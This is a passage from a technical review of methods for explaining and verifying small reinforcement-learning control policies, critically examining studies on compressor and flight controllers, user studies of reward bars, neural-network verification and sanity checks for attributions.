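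Elashkin and Grumberg also tested a PPO agent in an empty six-by-six grid, where it had to reach a goal by turning and moving forward. For one state, the region in which the agent kept moving forward contained 16 states. For another, the region contained only two states, and moving the agent up one cell made it turn right. They interpret the small region as brittle behaviour. However, an empty grid often has several equally short routes to the goal, so a different action isn't necessarily worse. The engineer would have to compare the returns to find out whether it is.

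The regions can also include states that the agent can never reach. In the taxi task, only 404 of the 500 states are reachable. One region could therefore be larger than another partly because it includes states that never occur.

To use the method on the lander, the engineer would have to divide its continuous readings into steps. With ten intervals per reading, as before, there are four million states, which such a small network can evaluate quickly. But the result would no longer be exact, because the action could change between grid points. The step sizes also determine how distance is measured, so if one step is 0.1 radians of tilt or 0.5 units of speed, the method treats these changes as equally large. If the commands are continuous, they change slightly almost everywhere, so the engineer would also need a tolerance, such as 0.1, to decide when two commands count as the same.

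### One decision or a whole run

Changing an input can have a large effect on one command but almost none on the whole run, because the controller can correct the error at the next step. A change that barely affects one command can also have a large effect on the run. The cart example shows why a single comparison can't distinguish these cases.

If the cart is at x = 0.1 but its position sensor reads 0.5, the mean command is −0.25 instead of −0.05. The false reading could come from a glitch that lasts one step, a constant offset of 0.4, or a scale error that multiplies every reading by five. The table shows the cart's position in each case, without random noise in the commands.

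| Steps after the first false reading | One-step glitch | Constant offset | Scale error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| 2 | −0.075 | −0.275 | 0.225 |
| 5 | −0.009 | −0.384 | −0.759 |
| 10 | 0.000 | −0.400 | 5.77 |

The first command is the same in all three cases, so any saliency score based on it is the same too. After the glitch, the controller brings the cart back to the mark. With the offset, the cart settles 0.4 metres away. With the scale error, each move overshoots by more than the last, because the position changes from x to x − 2.5x = −1.5x at every step. For this controller, any scale factor above four makes the error grow.

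Beechey and colleagues (2023) make a related distinction between local and global explanations of performance. For a local explanation, they hide inputs only when the agent is in the state of interest, while for a global one they hide inputs in every state and average the resulting contributions over the states the agent normally visits. In a small grid, the global values were 1.43 for the horizontal coordinate and 0.64 for the vertical one, but the vertical coordinate had a negative local value in one state because knowing it alone made the agent more likely to choose the wrong action.

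The Amidar experiment by Atrey and colleagues also changed an input, the score, over whole episodes. The changes led to early deaths that the saliency maps hadn't predicted. An engineer can run a similar test on a small controller by simulating pairs of runs with the same starting state and random draws, and introducing a sensor fault into one run of each pair. The fault's starting time and duration matter, because an error just before touchdown leaves less time for correction than one high above the pad.

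The simulator should change only the reading that the actor receives and calculate the reward from the true state. If the reward is calculated from the faulty reading, it can fail to reflect the fault's effect on performance, as in the earlier example of a position sensor that always reads one metre too high.

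## Reports from applied controllers and studies with users

Researchers have used these methods to explain policies for factory compressors and aircraft, in simulations based on real equipment. Some used an explanation to predict what the policy would do, then checked the prediction. Others checked only that the explanation made physical sense.

### A compressed-air controller

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), Bezold, Wagner and colleagues trained a PPO policy to run a tool factory's compressors. The factory has one on/off compressor, two variable-speed compressors and about 5 cubic metres of storage. They configured the simulator using measurements from about two weeks of operation.

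The policy receives the tank pressure, a forecast of air demand for the next one to five time steps of five seconds each, and the current level of each compressor. With three forecast values it has seven inputs, one fewer than the lander. The network has two fully connected layers of 128 units and a recurrent part, a long short-term memory (LSTM), which carries information from one step to the next. The reward is

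R = −(C_energy + P_pressure + P_switching).

C_energy is the cost of electricity. P_switching is a penalty for switching the on/off compressor more often than its hourly limit allows. P_pressure is a constant times max(0, p/p_ref − 1), where p is the tank pressure and p_ref the reference pressure.

This pressure penalty is zero below the reference pressure. Under the published formula, a policy could therefore earn the maximum reward of zero by switching everything off, which would leave the factory without air. The trained policy kept the pressure up, so the training setup probably included something that the formula omits, such as a penalty for low pressure. An engineer splitting this reward into components would need to know what was omitted, since it may be the main reason the compressors run.

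On one representative day of recorded demand, the policy kept average pressure lower than the installed controller had, stayed below the 8-bar limit and used about 4 per cent less energy. Bezold and colleagues leave tests over more days to later work. They don't say whether the installed controller's energy use was measured or simulated. If it was measured, an error of a few per cent in the simulated compressors would be as large as the saving.

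### Three explanations of the compressor policy

Bezold and colleagues first changed the inputs directly, holding the pressure at one of five values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar while raising the demand forecast from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. At the lower pressures, compressor output rose with forecast demand, smoothly with one compressor and in jumps with three. The researchers interpret the jumps as a learned rule for starting another compressor. For the on/off compressor, a jump could also come from the threshold that converts its command into on or off. Three of the five pressures were above the 8-bar limit, so much of this test covers states that a good controller avoids.

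They then averaged the absolute gradient of the command over 800 random states. Pressure had the largest effect in every version, followed by the first forecast value, while the compressor levels had little effect.

Finally, they estimated Shapley values with SHAP, using 120 random states and a background set of 1,024. Pressure and the first forecast value again usually ranked highest. The exception was the version with three compressors and three forecast values, where SHAP ranked the level of compressor 1 above the first forecast value, whereas the gradients had ranked that forecast value above all the compressor levels.

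Bezold and colleagues conclude that the policy anticipates demand. But a controller that only reacted to demand would also depend on the first forecast value, because that value covers just the next five seconds and current demand isn't among the inputs. Forecasts further ahead would matter more to a controller that planned, yet they contributed little. Training a second policy with current demand in place of the forecast would test the claim.

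### Whether the explanations could have been wrong

If the policy had wrongly lowered its output as demand rose at low pressure, the fault would have been obvious in the curves from the input sweep.

The importance rankings had no comparable test. Bezold and colleagues suggest, without testing these explanations, that the compressor levels may rank low because lower-level controllers carry out the commands, because the policy deals with pressure and demand first, or because the choice of compressor matters little for efficiency. The low ranking could also indicate a problem, since a policy that avoids excessive switching needs to know whether the on/off compressor is running. The LSTM might retain that information, but the paper doesn't report what the LSTM stored during the tests.

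The calculation may have hidden the effect of the compressor levels, because it explains the sum of all the commands. If a level reading raises one compressor's command by 0.3 and lowers another's by 0.3, its Shapley value for the sum is zero, even though the reading moves load from one machine to the other. An engineer could test the ranking by holding the level readings constant in the simulator and measuring the change in energy use, pressure and switching.

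Bezold and colleagues also applied SHAP to a policy after only five training iterations. The level of compressor 1 ranked highest, which they call incorrect. But a barely trained network may respond most to that input, so the ranking may correctly describe a bad policy. If researchers blame every implausible ranking on poor training, no ranking can count against SHAP. The comparison is still evidence that the ranking depends on the network's weights and not only on the choice of test states.

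### Agreement between gradients and Shapley values

Bezold and colleagues describe the agreement between gradients and SHAP as "robust evidence" that pressure and forecasts govern the policy. For a linear policy, however, the two methods have to be closely related. If the command is a weighted sum of inputs xⱼ with weights wⱼ, and SHAP replaces hidden inputs independently, then

gradient = wⱼ and φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ),

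where φⱼ is the Shapley value and x̄ⱼ the input's average. The average size of φⱼ is therefore the size of the weight times the input's average distance from its mean.

Suppose the command is −1.5p + 0.6d, where the rescaled pressure p is spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3 and the rescaled demand d between 0 and 1. The gradients for p and d are 1.5 and 0.6 in size, a ratio of 2.5, while the Shapley values average 0.225 and 0.15 in size, a ratio of 1.5. Bezold and colleagues also found that pressure led the other inputs by more in the gradients than in the Shapley values. The inputs' different ranges may be enough to explain this difference.

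Their plots show that the Shapley values for pressure and the first forecast value change almost linearly with those inputs, so the agreement is mostly expected. Comparing the two methods can reveal some coding errors, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both analyse the same network with randomly generated states. Both would be misleading if those states were unrealistic or the LSTM's contents were wrong.

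### Flight control laws rebuilt from Shapley values

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning* (de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen, 2023), from Delft University of Technology, reports a test of whether an explanation could reproduce a controller's commands. The controller used incremental dual heuristic programming, an actor-critic method that keeps adjusting the actor's weights during flight. The actor has one hidden layer of ten tanh units and no biases. The part that controls the elevator has four inputs and only 50 weights.

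In a simulated Cessna Citation, the controller had to follow a pitch-rate command that oscillated at a fast or a slow frequency near the stall, and a roll-rate command at 13 degrees of sideslip. For each task, the researchers chose a stretch of flight, fixed the weights at their midpoint values and calculated the Shapley values. The values formed nearly straight lines for every input, even near the stall.

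They then fitted a line to each input's Shapley values, combined the lines into a linear controller and fed it the recorded flight states. It closely reproduced the aileron and rudder commands in the roll task but failed in both pitch tasks. At the fast frequency, the rebuilt elevator command had the right shape but mostly the wrong size. At the slow frequency, it lacked a second oscillation that was present in the real command.

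De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen suspected that the changing weights had caused the mismatch, although the weights had varied by less than 10 per cent of the largest weight. They divided the fast task into ten parts and one cycle of the slow task into six, then repeated the analysis. The slopes differed between parts, and the rebuilt commands matched better than before. Each part was still close to linear, except during stall recovery. They conclude that the controller continually adjusts a linear law, much as conventional flight controllers switch between linear laws for different conditions.

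This test is stronger than a plausibility check, because the first explanation failed it. The improved fit is weaker evidence, since dividing a recording into more parts usually improves the fit. Ten parts with four slopes each give 40 adjustable numbers, almost as many as the actor has weights. A more direct test would run the actor with fixed weights on the recorded states. If the fixed-weight actor also missed the second oscillation, the changing weights would be responsible.

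Near-linear laws are also less surprising than the paper suggests. A tanh unit is almost linear for small inputs, with tanh(0.3) = 0.291. Reversing the sign of all the inputs to a tanh network without biases always reverses its output, so the network can't approximate every function, although the paper assumes it can. The paper's result doesn't carry over to a fixed PPO policy, which can't adjust its slopes during flight. The paper mentions preliminary results in which soft actor-critic controllers learned much more non-linear laws.

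The commanded sideslip angle in the paper was 13 degrees throughout, so replacing it with another recorded value changed nothing, and its Shapley value had to be zero. The researchers took the zero as a sign that the controller didn't rely on the command, but the network may have used this constant input in place of the missing biases.

### Reward components for pitch control

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control through Reward Decomposition* (Lemos, 2022), a Delft master's thesis, used a deep Q-network with a separate network for each reward component to control the pitch of a linear model of the same type of aircraft. Twenty times a second, the agent moved the elevator by 0.1 degrees in either direction or left it alone.

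The tracking penalty was the pitch error divided by 30 degrees, capped at 1. A comfort penalty of 0.3 applied when the load factor, which is 1 g in level flight, was outside 0.7 to 1.3 g. An altitude penalty of 0.6 applied below 1,900 metres. Lemos multiplied all the penalties by ten at altitudes of 1,915 metres and above to make training more stable.

In one test, the pitch command would have taken the aircraft below the altitude limit. In the reward-difference explanation at 18.6 seconds, tracking outweighed altitude, and the agent did not move the elevator. Two seconds later, altitude outweighed tracking and the agent began to pull up. As with the agents of Juozapaitis and colleagues, the explanation correctly shows the comparison that determined the agent's choice.

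The factor of ten complicates its meaning. With a pitch error of 15 degrees, the penalty per step is 5 above 1,915 metres but only 1.1 below the altitude limit (0.5 for tracking and 0.6 for altitude). When the pitch error is large, the reward therefore penalises breaking the altitude limit less than staying high. As the aircraft descends, altitude can gain relative weight partly because future tracking errors will incur smaller penalties.

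The explanations also helped diagnose a fault. At 12 seconds, the aircraft briefly strayed from the commanded pitch because the comfort component determined the action, although the load factor was near 1 g and well within its limits. Lemos concluded that the comfort values were wrong and suggested a more gradual comfort reward, but tested neither the diagnosis nor the remedy. Lemos could have checked the diagnosis by simulating both actions from that moment and adding up the comfort penalties. An ordinary deep Q-network made similar errors, with no indication of their cause.

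Across 25 runs per method, the two types of agent learned about equally well, but the decomposed version took almost three times as long to train. The thesis claims that the explanations make the controller easier for end users such as pilots to understand, but no pilots took part.

### Reward bars and saliency maps in a strategy game

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested explanations on 124 participants recruited at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four quadrants at each decision. It was trained with a decomposed version of SARSA, a value-based method, and used a separate image-based network for each of six reward types.

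One group saw only the game. The other groups also saw saliency maps, bars showing the component action values, or both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice before seeing the choice and its explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

The table shows the results for the descriptions. The last two columns are calculated from the published F statistics, and the final column assumes groups of equal size.

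| Comparison | F | p | Variation explained | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 8.37 | 0.005 | 12 per cent | 0.74 |
| All who saw reward bars against the rest | 6.45 | 0.012 | 5 per cent | 0.46 |
| All who saw saliency maps against the rest | 3.00 | 0.086 | 2 per cent | 0.31 |

Anderson and colleagues conclude that participants needed both explanations to improve significantly over the control group. This doesn't establish that both are better than reward bars alone, because they don't report that comparison. They also randomly assigned treatments to whole sessions rather than to individuals. If people in the same session had something in common, the true p-values would be higher than those reported.

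The scoring may also have favoured the reward bars. Participants earned a quarter of the basic score for saying that the agent maximises its score, and the tutorial introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. Of the 46 participants who mentioned this goal, 36 had seen the bars.

Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent predicted penalties for damaging its own side even when it attacked enemies. These predictions came from training with SARSA, which learns the value of a policy that still explores and sometimes attacks friendly units at random. The trained agent had stopped exploring, so the bars showed a real error in its value estimates.

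Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. At three decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the control group predicted best. At two others, no group did better than guessing among four quadrants. Predictions didn't improve over the session in any group. Participants with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for all the other groups combined.

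### Summaries of a policy's behaviour

Reward bars explain one decision at a time. A policy summary instead shows a small selection of moments from many runs, so that people can judge the policy as a whole. HIGHLIGHTS, a widely used method, ranks each state by

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a),

the gap between the best and worst action values. Grushin and colleagues used the same gap as their proxy for criticality in deep Q-learning agents. The choice of formula matters. If three actions have values of 10, 9.8 and 2, the gap is 8, but the gap between the best two actions is only 0.2. The state is important for avoiding the worst action and unimportant for choosing between the other two. A summary of a PPO policy would need simulated action values or another measure of importance.

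In *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems*, Feit, Metzger and Pohl (2022) study a value-based agent that controls a web application. They select moments of conflict, when one reward component strongly favours an action the agent did not choose. An engineer can raise the threshold for how strong this preference must be to see fewer, clearer conflicts.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports two user studies that combined policy summaries with reward bars, one using a motorway simulation and the other Pacman. Participants saw either HIGHLIGHTS states or frequently visited states, with or without bars, and had to work out the agents' priorities. In the motorway study, for example, one agent earned 8 points for keeping to the right-hand lane, 3 for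 changing lanes and 1 for speeding up, while another earned 1, 5 and 8 for the same actions. All the agents were double deep Q-networks, with a fully connected network and 25 inputs for the motorway and an image-based network for Pacman.

Reward bars helped participants identify the agents' priorities in both studies, and helped more than HIGHLIGHTS did. HIGHLIGHTS helped in Pacman, and combining it with the bars helped when an agent's preferences differed only slightly. The bars helped even though participants who had them saw still images, while those without them watched short videos.

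The task suited reward bars, because they display the values of the components that participants had to rank. In Pacman, the correct answers were also partly circular, because Septon and colleagues determined each agent's true priorities from its action values and its play, and the bars showed participants those action values split into components.

### Understanding, prediction and trust

Someone may be able to identify an agent's priorities without being able to predict its next action, and vice versa. A person who has watched hundreds of landings may know when the lander will fire its engine without knowing which sensor readings matter. Another may know that the policy balances saving fuel against landing softly but be unable to predict which will take priority at a given height.

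Trust is a separate measure, and more of it isn't always better. Suppose a controller would crash in 10 of 100 landings. After seeing one explanation, an operator lets it complete all 100 and prevents no crashes. After seeing another, the operator takes over 15 times and prevents eight crashes. The first explanation produces more trust, but the second is more useful. Lemos cites a later journal version of the study by Anderson and colleagues as evidence that reward bars increase trust. The 2019 paper reports descriptions and predictions but no measure of trust.

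Studies can also measure people's opinion of an explanation. According to Cheng and colleagues, evaluations often begin by asking participants whether they find the explanation coherent and sufficient. An operator could find it both and still misjudge the next landing.

### Why a user study can't establish faithfulness

Participants can compare an explanation with the policy's behaviour and with their own expectations, but not with the network's computation. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants judged whether saliency maps matched video clips of Pacman. They were right 56.5 per cent of the time in the first half of the trials and 65.5 per cent in the second. The study also measured whether participants' own explanations agreed with the maps, so a participant who believed a map that marked the wrong object would still have scored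 well.

The two cart policies described earlier behave identically as long as the two position sensors agree, but the first uses only one sensor and the second uses both equally. If participants saw a chart that gave each sensor half the credit, they would find it equally convincing for both policies and make equally good predictions, even though it describes the computation of only the second.

A study could ask participants to predict the command when the first sensor fails. The chart would lead them to the wrong answer for the policy that ignores the second sensor. But the researcher needs the policy's actual output to score the predictions, and could compare the chart with that output without any participants.

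## Checks that a small network makes possible

An engineer can directly test explanations of a network as small as the lander's policy. Some tests give exact answers. Others take a few seconds of computing or a few extra training runs, and would take far more computation for an agent that works from images.

### The exact sensitivity of each command

Let x be the list of inputs. A policy with two hidden layers computes

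f(x) = W₃φ(W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

where W₁, W₂ and W₃ are matrices of weights, b₁, b₂ and b₃ are lists of biases, and φ is the activation function that each hidden unit applies to its weighted sum z. By the chain rule, the derivatives of all the commands with respect to all the inputs are

J(x) = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁.

J is the Jacobian, which has one row per command and one column per input. D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices containing the slope of φ at each unit's current z. A tanh unit has a slope of 1 − tanh²(z). A ReLU unit outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope is 1 or 0.

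For the continuous lander, the Jacobian J contains 16 sensitivities. Calculating them takes 9,472 multiplications, twice as many as calculating the commands, so an engineer can log the exact J at every step of every run. If the training code rescales an input by dividing it by a constant, dividing that input's column of J by the same constant gives the sensitivity per physical unit. If a method meant to measure local sensitivity gives different numbers, there is an error in its theory or its code.

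### A switch that the gradient misses

A ReLU unit is on when z is positive and off when z is negative. As long as no unit switches, D₁ and D₂ stay fixed and the command is exactly linear in the inputs. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) writes this as W_r x + b_r, where r labels the region of states that share one pattern of on and off units. The Jacobian is W_r throughout the region.

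The Jacobian contains no information about what happens beyond the region's boundary. Take a policy with two hidden units that sets the lander's main-engine command from height h alone:

f(h) = −0.4 + 8 ReLU(0.5 − h) − 8 ReLU(0.4 − h).

A negative command keeps the engine off.

| Height | Units that are on | Slope | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | None | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | First | −8 | Rises from −0.4 to 0.4 as height falls |
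| Below 0.4 | Both | 0 | 0.4 |

At h = 0.52, height can affect the engine even though the gradient is zero. Lowering the height reading by 0.01 changes nothing, but lowering it by 0.1 raises the command to 0.24 and starts the engine. The gradient is also zero at h = 0.3, where the engine is running.

The engineer can calculate how large a perturbation to try. At h = 0.52 the first unit has z = −0.02, and z rises by as much as h falls, so the unit switches when h falls by 0.02. The same calculation works for any unit in a larger network, as long as no other unit switches first.

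Cohan and colleagues used this idea to count every region a policy passes through. They follow a straight line between two successive states and solve for the points where each unit switches, one layer at a time. An engineer can use the same procedure to compute exactly how the command changes as a single input varies. The command changes linearly between switches, so its highest and lowest values must occur at a switch or at an end of the input's range.

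The number of switches is manageable. Cohan and colleagues trained PPO policies with 32 to 192 hidden units on four simulated robots, using five seeds per configuration. Lines through the whole input space crossed roughly one boundary per unit, which would mean about 128 crossings for a network the size of the lander's. Training increased the number of crossings along the final policy's path by only about 50 per cent, and a check on Lunar Lander also showed a gradual increase. The count doesn't measure how much the slope changes at each boundary. The slope may barely change or, as in the two-unit example, go from 0 to −8.

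A tanh network has no such regions, because its Jacobian changes slightly from one state to the next. The Jacobian can still fail to show a nearby switch in a steep tanh unit, because the unit's slope is close to zero on both sides of the switch.

### Plots over pairs of inputs

Sweeping one input at a time can miss an effect that appears only when two inputs change together. Suppose a unit adds ReLU(v − h − 0.5) to the engine command, where v is the lander's falling speed and h is its height, and the lander is at v = 0.4 and h = 0.9. Raising only v to 1, or lowering only h to 0, leaves the command unchanged, but doing both raises it by 0.5. The effect appears as a raised corner on a plot of the command over speed and height.

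The lander has six continuous inputs, which form 15 pairs, and four combinations of leg contacts. Plotting every pair for each combination on a 100-by-100 grid takes 600,000 evaluations, or a few seconds of computing. Each plot holds the other inputs fixed, so the engineer should repeat the plots at several recorded states. Marking the states visited in training shows where on each plot the policy had practice.

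Even a fine grid tests the policy only at selected states, so it can miss faults between them, and random sampling has the same weakness. If a policy misbehaves in one hundred-thousandth of a box of states, 10,000 random samples will miss the fault about 90 per cent of the time.

### From samples to a guarantee

Bounds on the policy's output hold for every state in a box. Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to compute them, replaces each number in the calculation with a range. For the two-unit policy with h between 0.3 and 0.6, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 0.2 and the second's between 0 and 0.1. The command therefore lies between −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2 and −0.4 + 1.6 = 1.2.

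The bound from interval arithmetic is correct but loose, because the true range is −0.4 to 0.4. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, although both depend on the same height. It therefore combines the first unit's highest output with the second's lowest, which never occur together. The engineer needs a tighter bound to prove that the command stays below 0.5.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents the verifier α,β-CROWN, which encloses each unit's curve between two straight lines and carries the lines through the network. The inputs stay in the formula, so opposing effects can cancel. For the two-unit policy, the best choice of lines gives an upper bound of 0.67. That is still above 0.5, so the verifier splits the box at h = 0.4 and bounds each half separately. The bound is 0.4 on both halves, so the claim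 holds for every height in the range.

The verifier returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". It can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) notes that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is fast in every case. The verifier will probably answer quickly for a small network, but this isn't guaranteed.

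Verification can also test explanations. If someone claims that the leg sensors don't affect the engine command above a certain height, the engineer can connect two copies of the actor, one with a leg reading of 0 and the other with 1, and bound the difference between their commands. The critic is also small enough to verify. Every reward in the cart example is zero or negative, so a critic that returns a positive value anywhere in the box is wrong there, and the engineer can prove this without simulation.

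An engineer may want a map of the states in which the policy chooses an unsafe action, rather than a yes-or-no answer. The survey compares three approximate methods for this on a Lunar Lander policy with discrete actions. They found 75 to 77 per cent of the unsafe region in 12 to 85 seconds. Two of them allowed an error of 0.3 to 0.5 per cent in return for speed. Such a map helps to locate faults, but it misses about a quarter of the unsafe region, so a state outside it may still be unsafe.

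### What a guarantee over a box leaves out

The guarantee covers only one decision. A verifier would confirm that the faulty cart policy with a mean of +0.5x never commands a move of more than 1 metre between x = −2 and x = 2, even though the policy drives the cart away from the mark.

A guarantee about a whole run requires a model of the machine. One approach is to bound the next state, use that bound as the new box and repeat. For the good cart policy, which has a mean of −0.5x, using separate intervals for position and command widens the range from −2 to 2 to −3 to 3 after one step and to about −15 to 15 after five, when the cart's real range is −0.06 to 0.06. Linear bounds on position and command together avoid this overestimate here, but for a nonlinear network some of it remains and builds up over time.

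Another approach is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step. For the cart without noise, x² works, because the next position is 0.5x and its square is 0.25x². The α,β-CROWN tutorial shows how to check this kind of condition for a network and a model together, with a small tolerance around the target, where the quantity can't fall further.

All of this depends on the model. With the fivefold sensor error described earlier, the cart moves to −1.5x and x² grows, so the proof no longer applies. A bound on the mean command doesn't limit commands that the controller samples from a Gaussian. The box may also contain impossible states, so the engineer has to check whether a counterexample can occur.

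When the states are discrete and the model is known, the engineer can check every state the policy can reach. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) lists these states by following only the policy's own actions, then uses a program called Storm to calculate values that are exact for the model, such as the probability of an unsafe state.

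They then explain the policy by measuring which hidden units tend to be active together in the verified states. This is weaker evidence, because a unit can correlate strongly with many others and still have no effect on the action, for instance if its outgoing weights are zero. Removing the unit and verifying the policy again would test its role directly.

An engineer can also use a map of unsafe states during operation. *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer that corrects a simulated aquatic drone's actions when they would lead into such states or towards obstacles. The layer reduced a PPO policy's collision rate from 11.22 per cent to zero, and the success rate rose from 84.2 to 87.0 per cent. Training PPO with a collision penalty had already cut collisions to 0.007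 per cent without the layer. When such a layer changes a command, an explanation of the machine's behaviour must cover the layer as well as the actor.

### Randomising the weights

An explanation of a network should change when the network does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and comparing the explanation with the original after each step. They also randomised individual layers while leaving the others as trained.

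The networks were mostly image classifiers, though one was a fully connected network that recognised handwritten digits. Plain gradients changed when the weights changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through ReLU units, produced almost the same picture whatever the weights were. These pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

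Some methods passed or failed depending on whether the comparison used size or sign. Integrated gradients and the product of input and gradient kept similar sizes after randomisation, but their signs changed. For example, suppose a linear policy has inputs of 2 and 0.1 and random weights between −1 and 1. The product of input and weight is larger in size for the first input 97.5 per cent of the time, so a ranking by size mostly reflects the inputs, while the sign of each product depends on the weight.

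*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail a weight-randomization check even if it is sensitive to the weights, and notes that integrated gradients pass when the comparison includes signs. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome also depends on the task. Both plain and guided backpropagation passed on tasks built so that the relevant object was known.

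Huber and colleagues applied the test to their deep Q-networks for Atari games. The blur method's results depended less on the output layer's weights than those of a similar method that covers patches of the image. This may be partly because the blur method sums the squared changes in the action scores. If the output weights are random, this sum is on average proportional to the squared change in the last hidden layer, so regions that strongly affect that layer keep high scores. For the lander, the engineer can avoid this problem by explaining each command separately.

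With only eight inputs, two unrelated rankings can correlate by chance. Their rank correlation has a standard deviation of 0.38, so a single correlation of 0.4 is no sign of failure. The engineer should average over many states and many sets of random weights, which takes little compute for a network this small.

The other three methods can fail this test. If the engineer randomises the actor and leaves the separate critic alone, the value estimate stays the same in every state, and so do the component values that a critic assigns to two given actions. The entropy of a Gaussian policy with a constant spread doesn't change either. These readings therefore don't describe how the actor computes its command.

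### Inputs without information and planted faults

An engineer can add a ninth input to the trained lander policy and give it weights of zero. The policy's behavior doesn't change, so any credit for the new input comes from the explanation method. This is a fair test of methods meant to describe the network's computation. Shapley values with realistic replacement can credit the new input without being wrong if it is correlated with a real one.

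Another check is to retrain the policy with a random number as the ninth input. Training seldom reduces the new input's weights to exactly zero, so its importance score shows how high an irrelevant input can score. If a real input scores no higher, there is no good reason to call it important. If the random input ranks near the top, the Jacobian shows whether the scoring method is wrong or the policy actually responds to noise.

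A similar test applies to reward components. The engineer adds a component that no action can influence, such as a random number drawn at each step, and trains a component critic. For that component, the predicted difference between any two actions should be zero.

Planting a fault in the network tests whether an explanation method can find it. For example, an extra unit could add 4 ReLU(ω − 2) to the lander's side-engine command, where ω is the rate of rotation. The unit has no effect until ω exceeds 2, so gradients from ordinary flights will miss the fault, but a wide sweep of ω or a bound on the command should find it. Greydanus and colleagues planted a similar dependence when they added hint pixels to Atari images.

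A test that involves planting faults in some policies is more convincing if the person using the explanation doesn't know which policies are faulty. If a coin toss decides whether each of 20 policies gets a fault, someone who guesses will be right about at least 15 of them only about 2 per cent of the time. Success shows that the method can find faults like the planted ones, but faults that arise in training may involve many units and be harder to find.

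### Repeats, seeds and known answers

Two explanations can differ because the policies differ or because the method is noisy. To separate the causes, the engineer trains several policies with different seeds and repeats the explanation several times for each.

Suppose an engineer scores five policies ten times each, and the average score for tilt has a standard deviation of 0.10 between policies. If repeats on the same policy have a standard deviation of 0.06, noise contributes only 0.06/√10 ≈ 0.02 to that figure, so the policies really differ. If the repeats' standard deviation is 0.30, noise alone would contribute 0.095, and nearly all the apparent difference could come from the method. The Jacobian has no such noise. Policies with different scores can still behave the same, as in the duplicated-sensor example, so the engineer should also compare their commands.

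When the best controller for a problem is known, it provides reference answers, as in the broker game of Wong and Campajola. For the cart, the best mean command is about −0.59x. If a trained network has a slope of −0.45, a faithful explanation must give −0.45, because −0.59 describes the best controller rather than this network. The cart's formulas also give the exact component values for a policy with a slope of −0.45, so the engineer can test the critic without simulation.

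### Rebuilding a policy from its explanation

If attributions capture how a policy chooses its actions, they should be enough to build a working copy. In *From Explainability to Interpretability*, Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) tried this with policies trained with PPO, A2C and a deep Q-network. They calculated Shapley values for the states in 100 runs and sorted the results into one group per action. They then found the states whose Shapley values lay midway between two groups and fitted a straight boundary through them.

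For the PPO policy in Cart-Pole, the result was

−0.193x − 0.523ẋ − θ − θ̇ + 0.0014,

where x and ẋ are the cart's position and speed, and θ and θ̇ are the pole's angle and rate of rotation. The rebuilt policy pushes left when the sum is positive and right otherwise. It earned the maximum of 500 points over ten episodes, as did the rules built from the other two policies.

Equal returns don't show that the copy makes the same decisions. The three rules all score 500 but differ considerably, with a position coefficient of −0.193 in one and −0.5 in another. Cart-Pole is easy enough that many linear rules can balance the pole. Comparing commands state by state, as de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen did for the Cessna, is a stricter test. The engineer could also rebuild a policy from shuffled attributions. If that policy also scored 500, the return would be useless as a test of the explanation.

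Li, Siddique and Cao report that in Mountain-Car, the rules built from PPO and A2C did better than the original policies and the returns of all three rules varied less. But the printed rules don't fit this result. The PPO rule pushes left when 0.35x − ẋ − 0.3 is positive. Gymnasium limits the position x to between −1.2 and 0.6 and the speed ẋ to between −0.07 and 0.07, so this expression can't exceed 0.21 + 0.07 − 0.3 = −0.02. The rule therefore always pushes right, as does the A2C rule, and the car is too weak to climb the hill that way. The coefficients may contain misprints, or the rules may use rescaled inputs. The method applies only to discrete actions. Li, Siddique and Cao suggest dividing continuous actions into steps but haven't tested this.

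### An actor that explains itself

Another option is to train an actor whose structure provides the explanation. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra, 2025) does this with PPO. The simulated task has three phones and three base stations. Each phone receives 13 numbers, such as signal strengths and the load on each station, and decides whether to connect to a station or disconnect from it.

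The actor calculates a score for each action as

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx + b,

where θ(x) is a list of 13 weights that a neural network produces afresh for every state, and b is an optional trained constant. The contribution of each input is its weight times its value. A penalty with strength λ discourages the weights from changing sharply between similar states.

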